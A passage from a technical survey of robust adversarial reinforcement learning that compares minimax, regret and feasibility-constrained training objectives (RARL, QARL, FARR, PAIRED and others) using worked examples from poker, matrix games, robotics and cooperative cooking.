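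Their remedy is to find the adversary's best response to each value of K before taking one small step in K. This resembles the leader-follower formulation, in which the protagonist commits first. They prove that the method converges to the equilibrium if it starts from a policy whose H-infinity norm is below 1. This norm measures how strongly the system amplifies the worst disturbance, weighted by the costs in the game. It is about 1.33 at K = −4.6, 0.95 at K = −6.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. After the researchers lowered the norm of the K = −4.6 policy below 1, even single alternating steps reached the equilibrium.

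The proof covers only linear systems, and the remedy works only if a suitable starting policy exists. If the penalty on the adversary's effort fell from 2.07 to below about 0.83, no value of K would bring the norm under 1. The adversary could then increase the objective value without limit against every policy of this form, and changing the update rule would not help. The same system can therefore have either kind of failure, depending on the size of the penalty.

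### Robust training that settles for too little

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found a failure of the learner in neural networks. Their adversary falsifies what the protagonist observes. In their theoretical setting, the adversary can only make changes too small to alter the best action. An ideal policy then loses nothing to the adversary, so the policy that is best in ordinary conditions also solves the minimax problem.

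In practice, minimax training lowered returns. The table gives average returns on four simulated robots, without an attack and under the worst of six kinds of attack. Ordinary training used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Minimax training added an adversary that minimises the return, and BARPO is the paper's proposed method.

| Robot | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: worst attack | Minimax: no attack | Minimax: worst attack | BARPO: no attack | BARPO: worst attack |
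|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 79 | 2101 | 1001 | 3684 | 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 336 | 2095 | 1270 | 4732 | 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | −213 | 1412 | 1079 | 4837 | 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 | −3107 | 1709 | 1648 | 5024 | 2825 |

Minimax training reduced ordinary return by between a third and nearly three quarters, and the resulting policies also did worse than the BARPO policies under the worst attack on all four robots. If the six attacks come close to the real worst case, the minimax-trained policies did not maximise the worst-case return they were trained on, whether or not the theoretical assumption is true of these robots. The loss of ordinary return therefore cannot be explained as the result of a correct worst-case solution, as it can for the cautious policies that the minimax objective prefers in some games.

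Li and colleagues attribute poor results to policies where the gradient vanishes even though much better policies exist elsewhere. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of fragile policies, which often lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one. Gradient ascent cannot cross this region of low return. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies led to such a poor solution.

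BARPO fixes this mainly by changing the adversary's objective. Its adversary looks for the false observation that most changes the protagonist's action probabilities, rather than the one that most lowers the protagonist's return. The protagonist also trains partly on ordinary, unattacked episodes. Even without those episodes, the new adversary raised returns in ordinary conditions by 75% to 156% over minimax training. In the theoretical setting, the best policy is the same under both objectives, so the new one helped by making that policy easier to find. Better results from a new objective are therefore weak evidence against the old one until someone checks whether the old learner was solving the old game.

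### Poker with one player forced to fold

The opposite mistake is to blame learning dynamics for an outcome that the rules make inevitable. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, studied Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. A player may then check or bet one more chip, and the other player can call or fold in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand.

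Halfway through training, Kujur removed the first player's ability to bet or call, so that it always checked and then folded to any bet. The opponent kept learning. The first player lost heavily with all six algorithms: 0.994 chips per hand with DQN, 0.927 with Q-learning and SARSA, 0.505 with NFSP, and 0.500 with PPO and REINFORCE. Against a fixed opponent that played the equilibrium of the original game, it lost only 0.228. Kujur concludes that co-adaptation, not the constraint, drives the collapse.

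An exact solution of the altered game suggests instead that the objective is at fault. An opponent that always bets wins the first player's chip on every hand, so the value of the game to the first player is −1. If the opponent checks, the cards decide who wins one chip, and the first player wins half the time, for an average of zero. An opponent that bets with probability b, whatever its card, therefore costs the first player b chips per hand on average.

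The Q-learning opponent chose a random action 15% of the time to keep exploring, and half of those random actions were checks. It therefore bet 92.5% of the time, which predicts a return of −0.925. The same calculation fits the other exploration rates:

| Random actions | Predicted return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.850 | −0.849 to −0.853 |
| 15% | −0.925 | −0.924 to −0.927 |
| 5% | −0.975 | −0.974 to −0.976 |
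| 1% (DQN, end of training) | −0.995 | −0.994 |

Kujur proves that the collapsed state is a Nash equilibrium of the altered game. The learner affects only how closely play approaches that state. The first player has only one policy left, so the milder results do not reflect better play on its part. An opponent that bet on a coin flip would produce a return of −0.5. Kujur attributes the milder results to PPO and REINFORCE, which could not become fully deterministic in the time available.

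The fixed opponent did less damage because its strategy was designed for a game in which the other player can call. In the standard equilibrium, it answers a check by betting every king, no queens and a third of its jacks, since a player who can call would exploit more frequent bluffing. Against someone who always folds, this strategy earns 2/9 of a chip, or 0.222, close to the observed 0.228. Freezing the opponent showed that the large losses require an opponent that adapts, but not that adaptation was a fault in the learning.

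The same reasoning explains the sharp threshold in the paper's title, since the training results jump where the value of the game does. When Kujur removed only the opening bet and left the first player free to call, Q-learning lost only 0.065 per hand. Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which the first player never opens with a bet, so this restriction leaves the value at −1/18. Removing the call as well lowers the value to −1.

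Remedies aimed at the learner had little effect, as one would expect. Rewarding randomness changed the return by at most 0.004, while giving the actions back restored normal play within four episodes. Kujur also tried PSRO, which trains against a population of policies, and writes that larger populations improved the first player's return. But the reported return fell from −0.275 with three policies to −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen. A decline is more plausible, since a larger population is more likely to contain a good response to a player who always folds.

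In a companion paper, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), an adversary learned which actions to remove. In the largest poker game, with 5,531 decision points for the victim, learned removal cost the victim 3.00 chips per hand, compared with 0.63 for random removal. In a smaller version, the victim did not recover with further training under a fixed pattern of removal. This result is consistent with a failure of the objective, but without the exact values of the restricted games, nobody can tell how much of the loss better learning could recover.

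### Making the adversary less rational at first

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi and colleagues keep RARL's final game and change the route to it. Their method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually makes it more competent. The adversary chooses each action a with probability proportional to

exp(−J(a)/α),

where J(a) is the return that the protagonist can expect if the adversary takes that action. The temperature α sets how rational the adversary is. At a very high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and as α approaches 0 the adversary almost always takes the most damaging one. The algorithm lowers α step by step, but only while the protagonist's expected return stays above a floor that the designer sets.

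The researchers tested QARL on 15 simulated tasks by freezing each trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it. They compared the results with SAC, an ordinary algorithm trained without an adversary. On average, QARL's return was 4.2% higher than SAC's, and RARL's was 5.7% lower. In tests without an adversary, where the robot's mass and friction varied, QARL's return was 48.7% higher than SAC's, and RARL's was 10.1% higher.

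RARL scored lower against a new adversary than SAC, which had trained without one, and this is further evidence of learner failure. The gap was widest on a task where a cart must swing up a pole and earns reward only near the goal. SAC scored 188 on this task, RARL 47 and QARL 203. RARL's protagonist probably could not find the reward while a competent adversary interfered from the start, whereas QARL's weak early adversary probably gave its protagonist time to find it. It is unclear how much better QARL is in general, since it beat RARL on only two of the four tasks in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

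If the objective is at fault, the curriculum can help in a limited way. In the matrix game with column E, suppose the protagonist mixes its two rows evenly. At temperature α = 5 the adversary plays E about 40% of the time, at α = 1 about 69%, and at α = 0.25 about 99.5%. At every positive temperature, the adversary still plays C and D a little, which keeps pushing the protagonist towards the even mix. The curriculum can therefore lead the protagonist to the most useful of the many tied solutions before that push fades.

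Once α is near 0, however, the adversary nearly always plays E, and nothing keeps the protagonist at the even mix. The curriculum also does not reduce excessive caution when caution is the correct answer. In the game of chicken, at any temperature, the adversary presses on at least half the time and yielding is the protagonist's better choice.

In games where the adversary has an unbeatable strategy, the floor on the return matters more than the temperature schedule. If that strategy would push the return below the floor, the algorithm stops lowering the temperature or raises it again, which keeps the adversary partly random. This protects learning because the players never reach the original minimax game. It also changes the objective in effect, and the final policy no longer has a worst-case guarantee.

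### Changing the payoff and the value estimates together

Wu and colleagues combine a new payoff with a new learner in a method called RACER. The adversary's reward for each step becomes

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) is a non-negative risk score for the state s. The score grows when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses reward for keeping the robot in a state where it is already falling, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

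The change to the learner is in its critics, two networks that estimate future return. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid optimism. Under adversarial pressure the estimates can differ widely, and always taking the lower one makes the protagonist too pessimistic. RACER adds a training penalty proportional to the squared difference between the estimates, scaled by their typical size.

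The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two changes. Both contributed to the protagonist's return under altered physics. The risk score mainly sped up early learning, and the critic penalty mainly made training steadier. These results are consistent with faults in both the payoff and the learner, but they do not establish either, because a new payoff can also make the old game's solution easier to learn. The return also did not consistently rise or fall with the strength of the critic penalty. On a walking task, it was 214 without the penalty, 205 at a moderate strength and 264 at a tenth of that strength, with standard deviations of around 50 over five runs.

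Better critics cannot fix a failure of the objective. If every policy earns the same return against the adversary, accurate critics will estimate the same return for every policy. The risk score can fix such a failure if the unbeatable strategy leads to states with a high score. The adversary gives up that strategy only when the extra risk penalty exceeds what it gains by lowering the return further. The designer also has to know in advance what a hopeless state looks like. For example, a score based on height and posture would not deter an adversary that held an upright robot in place.

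So and colleagues address the two problems separately. They repair the objective by replacing the full set of starting conditions with the largest subset in which some policy can stay safe, which their algorithm estimates during training. They help the learner by repeatedly returning it to conditions that it once solved and now fails, so that it does not cycle between skills. This help is useful only if the estimated subset excludes the impossible conditions, since even a few of them would make all policies tie again.

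## Limiting what the adversary can do

If the minimax objective fails because the adversary has an option that no protagonist can withstand, the designer can remove that option or penalize its use. The simplest way is to lower the limit on the adversary's force. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart while an adversary pushes it. A designer can try several force ranges and keep the widest one in which the protagonist still learns. A simulated warehouse is harder because its layout, objects and traffic all vary, and some combinations put an item out of reach or permanently block a corridor. Tuning every range by hand soon becomes impractical, so researchers have looked for limits that need fewer decisions.

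### Small steps and gradual changes

One approach keeps the adversary close to behaviour that already occurs in training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, developed an algorithm called M3DDPG for games with several learning agents, such as a chase in which three slow predators hunt a faster prey. During training, each agent i has a critic Q_i, which estimates its return from the situation x and everyone's actions. When agent i updates its policy, the algorithm supposes that the other agents had acted slightly worse for it than they did. Finding the most harmful actions exactly would take too long, so the algorithm takes a single gradient step of size η from the action a_j that agent j really chose:

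a_j* = a_j − η ∇Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N),

where the gradient is with respect to a_j.

The step size η also limits the adversary. At η = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training. A very small η gives little protection, and a large one makes the one-step approximation so poor that the agents may fail to learn. Because gradients change in scale during training, one version fixes the step at a fraction η of the size of a_j. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the imagined action in this version differs from the real one by at most a tenth of the real action's size. Such an adversary can't easily turn a cook who is carrying plates into one who blocks the plate dispenser.

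Li, Wu and colleagues compared M3DDPG with the same algorithm without the minimax step in four small games. They froze each team of agents and trained a new opponent whose reward was the negative of the team's. The M3DDPG teams got a higher return in all four games. But the method covers only worst cases near the behaviour seen in training, and the researchers acknowledge that it may still do badly against an opponent with a drastically different strategy.

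Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, also limit how fast a disturbance may change. If p_t is what the adversary adds to the protagonist's observation or action at step t, it must satisfy both

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ δ.

Their reason is realism, since wind that blows hard from one side does not reverse a moment later. A protagonist that prepares for such reversals may become too conservative. In most of their experiments δ was ε/5, so a complete reversal took ten steps. If δ is 2ε or more, the second condition has no effect.

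Gradual change does not guarantee that the task is solvable. A constant push at full strength satisfies the second condition for any δ, and probably made the equal-strength adversary so destructive in the Hopper experiment of Dennis and colleagues. Only ε can rule out such a push. Liang and colleagues point out that the second condition can strengthen an attack, since a steady push makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance than an alternating one does.

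They tested this by attacking a protagonist from an earlier robust method under different values of the limit δ. The attack did the most damage at δ = 0.02 and less as the limit became looser. But a looser limit allows every disturbance that a tighter one does, so the true worst case cannot have become milder. The adversary's learning algorithm must have failed to find the worst case in the larger set, so a test with loose limits can make a protagonist look more robust than it is.

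Protagonists that trained against gradually changing disturbances to their observations earned 45% more reward on average than the strongest baseline when attacked in the same way. One baseline had trained against the same kind of disturbance with alternating updates, so limiting the disturbances does not fully explain the gain. The higher-scoring protagonists also trained with PSRO, the population method that Kujur tried. In each round, PSRO computes an equilibrium between the two players' populations of policies, trains a new policy for each player against the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds both policies to the populations.

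### Charging for force

In the linear-quadratic game that Zhang and colleagues studied, the adversary paid a fixed price for its effort, and the game had a good solution only if the price was high enough. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid choosing a price by dividing the protagonist's cost by the adversary's effort:

J = J₁ / J₂ = E[ Σ γ^k c_{k+1} ] / E[ Σ γ^k ‖w_k‖² ].

Here c is the cost of a step, which the protagonist minimises, and w is the adversary's force. Training uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose gradient for the adversary is

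∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂.

The adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force, J₂. Doubling every force quadruples J₂, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. Once a pole has fallen, extra force adds little cost, so the adversary does not benefit from using its maximum force. The protagonist's updates point in the same direction as in ordinary minimax training.

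The researchers tested the method on a cart that balances either one pole or two poles joined end to end. They trained 20 policies per method, then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The table compares the method's average cost, where lower is better, with that of the best of six other methods.

| Task | Force | Fractional objective | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
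| Two poles | 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Two poles | 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Two poles | 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Two poles | 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| One pole | 0 | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| One pole | 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |

With two poles and a force of 4, the new method let the poles fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, its advantage was small and only marginally significant. With one pole, it had no advantage, and its differences from RARL were within the variation between runs. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary would cause falls that are hard to recover from.

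An adversary that maximizes the ratio of cost to total squared force does best by pushing as little as possible. The cost is above zero even without a disturbance, because each episode starts slightly off balance. Suppose the cost is c₀ with no disturbance and c₀ + kD when the total squared force is D. The ratio is then c₀/D + k, which grows without limit as D approaches zero.

The actual algorithm adds 1 to each denominator in the gradient. In this example, with exact estimates, the adversary then pushes harder if k > c₀ + 1 and more gently otherwise, regardless of the current force. The added 1 acts as an implicit penalty that depends on the units of cost and force. Costs that jump when a pole falls do not follow this formula, which may be why the method worked with two poles. Lee and Lee offer no formal guarantee, since the ratio describes one pair of policies and does not bound the damage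 from other disturbances.

### Keeping the task solvable

Penalizing the adversary for effort doesn't help when it needs little effort to make the task impossible, as in the maze where two walls are enough to seal off the goal. Another option is to train an extra policy to estimate V*(ν), the best return that any policy could achieve against the adversary strategy ν.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, add this estimate to the adversary's objective:

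α · [ −R(μ, ν) ] + (1 − α) · V*(ν).

With α = 1, this is the minimax payoff. With α = 0.5, it is half the protagonist's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the protagonist's return. With α = 0, the adversary looks for the environment in which a good policy could get the highest return.

V* needs enough weight to keep the adversary from preferring impossible tasks. If we measure returns from the lowest value in the game, every policy earns 0 on an impossible task, so the adversary also scores 0. On a task where the best policy would earn v and the protagonist earns r, the adversary scores (1 − α)v − αr. It therefore does better with the impossible task when r/v exceeds (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.6, this happens once the protagonist earns more than two thirds of the achievable return on every solvable task. At α = 0.5 or below, it never happens, because r cannot exceed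 v.

The experiments fit this calculation. In a simulated moon landing, the adversary delayed the protagonist's commands by up to ten steps. Protagonists trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays. Those trained at 0.6 or 1 were too conservative, and those trained at 0 were not robust.

In another task, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 training iterations, the minimax adversary learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's return fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and under its final policy it drove into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move to the far one, out of the other car's way.

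The method also changes the learner. Huang and colleagues treat training as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, because a designer fixes the protagonist's policy before the world responds to it. With neural networks, the order of moves can change the outcome even in a zero-sum game. The protagonist, as leader, therefore anticipates the adversary's reaction. If θ and ψ are the two players' network weights, f is the protagonist's return and ψ*(θ) is the adversary's best response, the leader follows the gradient

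df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) · ∂f/∂ψ.

Ordinary policy-gradient training uses only the first term. The second term requires second derivatives, and the computation they need grows with the square of the number of weights. When α was fixed at 0.5 and only the learning rule changed, the rule with the second term gave steadier training than the alternatives. The improvement over standard minimax training in the merging task therefore comes from both a better objective and a better learning rule, in unknown proportions.

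### A penalty for infeasible tasks

The method of Lanier and colleagues, FARR, does not change how the adversary ranks solvable tasks. The designer chooses a threshold λ, and a task θ counts as feasible if some policy could earn at least λ on it. The protagonist's payoff in the game becomes

P if V*(θ) < λ, and R(μ, θ) otherwise,

where P is larger than any return in the game. The adversary receives the negative of this payoff, so an infeasible task is now the worst choice it can make. Lanier and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of a game with only the feasible tasks, provided that at least one exists. Nobody has to list those tasks in advance. The payment P teaches the protagonist nothing, since it does not depend on what the protagonist does, and in practice the protagonist trains on its ordinary return.

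In the matrix game with the ruinous column E, the best achievable return is 1 against C or D and −1 against E. With λ = 0, the adversary loses P for playing E, so it goes back to C and D, and the protagonist again has a reason to mix its two rows evenly.

The researchers first tested FARR in a grid game called Lava World. The protagonist starts on a small platform surrounded by lava, and the adversary hides a goal somewhere on the grid. The protagonist loses 1 point for each step before it reaches the goal, up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. The threshold is λ = −10, so every goal in the lava is infeasible.

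With the minimax objective, the adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the protagonist learned to jump in at once, because losing 15 points is better than searching in vain for 20 steps. Training on random goals led to the same behavior, since most squares are lava. Regret training mostly produced reachable goals, but not the mix of goals that was hardest for the protagonist. FARR gave the best worst-case return over the reachable goals.

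On three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the adversary set the distribution of random sideways forces on the torso. To determine which settings were feasible, the researchers trained seven policies on each of 121 combinations. They compared the methods at three thresholds per robot, from −1000 to 1000 on HalfCheetah and from 200 to 600 on the other two. The minimax adversary consistently chose the hardest forces, and its protagonists failed to learn. FARR's protagonists performed well in the worst feasible case at all the thresholds. Regret training did so only on HalfCheetah at 1000 and Hopper at 600, and random training only on Hopper at 600.

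These results came from PSRO, which the researchers used for all the game objectives so that differences between learners wouldn't affect the comparison. When they instead trained the players continuously against each other in Lava World, FARR's worst-case return on reachable goals never rose above −9. Penalising infeasible tasks had fixed the objective, but the learners still failed. Their policies cycled and were nearly deterministic most of the time, although the equilibrium requires the adversary to hide the goal unpredictably.

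FARR also takes a lot of compute, because it trains a separate policy to estimate V* for every candidate task. In these experiments, the algorithm drew three tasks at random in each round and computed the hardest mixture of the tasks so far, instead of training an adversary to design them. Random draws are unlikely to find the hardest feasible tasks when there are many settings to vary.

The estimate of V* can also be too low, because a policy that scores below λ may just be poorly trained. FARR can therefore discard hard but solvable tasks, which are the ones a robust protagonist most needs to train on.

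### Choosing the partners in advance

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, limit the adversary to a fixed list of partners. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with teammates one has never met. The researchers first collect a population of partner policies and then freeze them. A scenario σ specifies which of these partners take part and how many copies of the protagonist fill the remaining places, and one scenario has only copies. The adversary chooses nothing except the probability β(σ) of each scenario, and the objective is

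max over μ of [ min over β of Σ β(σ) U(μ, σ) ],

where U(μ, σ) is the average return of the protagonist's copies in that scenario. The solution is a policy with the highest possible return in its worst scenario.

This is still the plain minimax objective, and Villin and colleagues note that it can stall if the list contains a scenario in which every policy gets the lowest score. They therefore assume a non-degenerative population, defined as one in which, for every scenario σ, there are two policies μ₁ and μ₂ with

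U(μ₁, σ) ≠ U(μ₂, σ).

This condition means that every scenario has a spread above zero. It is weak because it still allows nearly degenerate scenarios. It also applies only to single scenarios, not to mixtures of them. In the matrix game, C and D each have a spread of 1, but an even mix of the two gives every policy a return of 0.5. That mix does as little harm as the even mix in rock-paper-scissors.

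Their first experiment was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The population had nine simple partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The table gives results with these partners.

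| Training | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| All scenarios equally likely | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

Maximin training worked as intended. By mostly defecting, the maximin policy earned 3 against a partner that always defects, which is the most any policy can earn against that partner. Its regret of 9.00 matches play against a copy of itself, since two defectors earn 3 each and two cooperators would earn 12 each.

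In this game, no other policy can have the same worst return and a lower worst regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. A policy can earn 3 from a constant defector only if it defects in the first round and again after every round of mutual defection. When two copies of such a policy play each other, both start by defecting. Each then sees what it would see against a constant defector, so both defect to the end. The regret of 9 is therefore part of the correct solution, and a better learner could not remove it.

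A better learner could improve the policy's behaviour towards partners who cooperate. The adversary settled on the constant defector, so the protagonist stopped encountering cooperation and never learned how to respond to it. Defecting in every round against tit-for-tat earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Cooperating in the second round and defecting in the third would earn 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. The objective does not reward this improvement, because the worst-case return would still be 3.

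In the other experiment, two cooks with a limited view of a kitchen prepared tomato soup together, and each delivery gave both 20 points. The researchers trained ten partners with different attitudes to risk and to the other cook's reward. For testing, they trained ten more in the same way and also used the partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. The table gives average and worst returns over two kitchens and three training runs.

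| Training | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 266.9 / 225.3 | 195.7 / 66.0 | 273.8 / 224.9 |
| Regret | 232.0 / 144.3 | 172.2 / 65.1 | 206.8 / 148.7 |
| All scenarios equally likely | 209.7 / 96.8 | 151.4 / 33.6 | 171.8 / 106.3 |
| Copies of itself only | 124.8 / 15.7 | 117.4 / 6.7 | 101.2 / 29.0 |

Maximin training had the highest average with all three groups, even though it ignores the average. The solution of the game in the third row is the policy with the best possible average over equally likely scenarios. Since maximin training achieved a higher average, the learner in the third row must have fallen short of that solution. In one of the kitchens, it never learned to handle at least one scenario. Villin and colleagues suspect that the maximin adversary helped by creating a curriculum, since it kept returning to the scenarios the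 protagonist handled worst.

The result shows that the plain minimax objective can train a capable cook when the list of partners is well chosen. Every partner on the list had learned to cook for a reward, so none was like the cook who blocks the plate dispenser to ruin the score. The result doesn't show that maximin is a better objective than regret for cooking, because regret training depends on estimates of the best achievable return in each scenario, and the researchers suspect that theirs were too rough.

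Cooking also gives the protagonist little reason to be cautious, because it can prepare for a clumsy partner and still work well with a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, preparing for a bad partner conflicts with working well with a good one. The protagonist had something to learn with every partner there, but the worst-case solution still lost most of the gains from cooperation.

### Who decides what is reasonable

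Caution also persists in robots with bounded adversaries. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, observe that policies trained for the worst permitted attack often do worse than they could when the attack is weak or absent. They propose training a small set of policies and choosing among them after deployment, according to the rewards that come in. If the set has n policies and each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall per episode over T episodes, compared with the best policy in the set, is at most

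2H √(n log n / T).

With five policies, reducing this bound to a tenth of the maximum return takes about 3,200 episodes. That may be acceptable for a machine that repeats a short task all day, but it is too slow for a car that has to drive safely in its first snowstorm.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) softens the objective instead. It trains the protagonist on its average return against the worst k of m adversaries, because a badly chosen range can distract the protagonist with unlikely events. In the matrix game, averaging over the worst two of the three columns again gives the protagonist a reason to mix the rows evenly. But if two adversaries have learned to play E, the average is −1 for every policy, and the protagonist again has no reason to prefer one over another.

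All these remedies require somebody to know which disturbances, tasks or partners are reasonable, and to express that as a step size, a rate of change, a threshold or a list of partners. Villin and colleagues chose the range of their partners' attitudes by trial and error, to keep them diverse but still cooperative. FARR requires only one number, and Lanier and colleagues recommend it mainly when that number follows from the task's requirements. Otherwise the designer has to search for it.

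Limiting the adversary too tightly removes the robustness it was meant to provide. The maximin cook's worst return fell from 225.3 with its training partners to 66.0 with new ones, even though the researchers had produced both groups by the same procedure. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for partners outside the training list. If every new scenario is within a distance ε of a training scenario, the worst return falls by at most εT²r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward in a round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, with ε = 0.5, T = 3 and r = 5, the permitted loss is 11.25. This exceeds the guaranteed return of 3, so the theorem provided no useful guarantee there, although the measured worst return stayed at 3.00.

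The game of chicken shows that FARR's threshold λ can determine which policy the protagonist learns. Each of the other driver's two moves can be treated as a task. Against a driver who presses on, the best achievable return is −1. If λ is −1 or lower, FARR keeps this driver and the protagonist learns always to yield. If λ is 0, FARR excludes this driver, and the protagonist learns always to press on and loses 10 points whenever it meets such a driver. The right threshold depends on how often real drivers yield, which the designer has to find out by observing them.

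## Rewarding the adversary for regret

FARR needs a threshold because it sorts tasks into feasible and infeasible ones. Regret uses the same information, the best return that any policy could earn, without a cut-off. If μ is the protagonist's policy and ν is a task chosen by the adversary, the adversary's payoff becomes

Regret(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of R(μ′, ν) − R(μ, ν).

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible task, because even the best policy does no better on it than the protagonist. Its reward is highest on tasks where the protagonist fails but another policy would succeed. Regret on a single task cannot exceed the task's spread in returns, so a nearly degenerate task gives the adversary almost no reward. The protagonist's incentive on any given task stays the same, because the best achievable return does not depend on its policy.

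In the matrix game with the ruinous column E, the protagonist's regret is:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary no longer has a reason to play E. A protagonist that plays A with probability q has a regret of 1 − q against C and q against D. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, so the even mix is now the only solution. Under the minimax objective, it scored the same as every other policy.

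### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

Decision theorists had compared such objectives long before anyone trained neural networks with them. They studied how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities of the possible situations. Dennis and colleagues match three classical answers to three ways of choosing training tasks. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all situations as equally likely, which corresponds to training on random tasks. Wald's maximin rule corresponds to the minimax adversary. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

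The three rules can all give different answers. The table below combines two examples from Dennis and colleagues, using simpler numbers. A score of 60 or more counts as success, and no agent can succeed at task 4.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Worst | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Steady | 60 | 60 | 60 | −1 | −1 | 44.75 | 40 |
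| Specialist 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | −1 | −1 | 49.75 | 100 |
| Specialist 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −1 | −1 | 49.75 | 100 |
| Specialist 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 49.75 | 100 |

Maximin selects the idle policy because idling avoids losing one point on an unsolvable task. Uniform sampling selects a specialist, which fails a solvable task. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, the only one that solves every solvable task.

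Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose every outcome is either a success, worth between S_min and S_max, or a failure, worth between F_min and F_max. Suppose also that the gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the range of values within either class, and that some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible. Then minimax regret selects a policy that does so. Such a policy has a regret smaller than the gap on every task, because its outcome is always in the same class as the best policy's. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap on that task, so it cannot minimise the maximum regret. Without the assumption about the gap, a policy could lower its maximum regret by failing a task where success adds little and scoring higher on tasks it already solves.

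The assumption is strict. In the paper's mazes, reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9M/T, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the limit. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the lowest is only 0.1 above failure, so the theorem does not apply to these mazes. The theorem also covers only policies that always succeed or always fail on a given task. In the table, a protagonist that picks one of the three specialists at random averages 66.7 on each of the first three tasks. Its largest regret is 33.3, lower than the steady policy's 40, although it fails a third of the time.

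Like maximin, minimax regret ignores how likely each situation is, but it avoids some of maximin's excessive caution. In the example where a bold policy earns 100 or −1 and a cautious one always earns 0, the bold policy's largest regret is 1 and the cautious one's is 100. In the game of chicken, however, yielding has a regret of 1 against a driver who yields, and pressing on has a regret of 9 against a driver who presses on. The minimax regret policy therefore yields 90% of the time, however often real drivers yield.

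In 1954, John Milnor compared the classical decision rules by listing the conditions each one satisfies. Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose policy A earns 8 on one task and 0 on another, and policy B earns 2 and 4. A's largest regret is 4 and B's is 6, so A ranks higher. If a policy that earns 0 and 10 becomes available, A's largest regret rises to 10 while B's stays at 6, so B ranks higher. In training, the ranking of two protagonists can therefore depend on which other policies count as achievable. This is a problem when those policies rely on information the protagonist lacks.

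### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a newly invented maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with another learner. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks: the adversary, the protagonist and an antagonist, which plays the same tasks as the protagonist but is allied with the adversary. Training repeats these steps:

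1. The adversary builds a task, such as a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.
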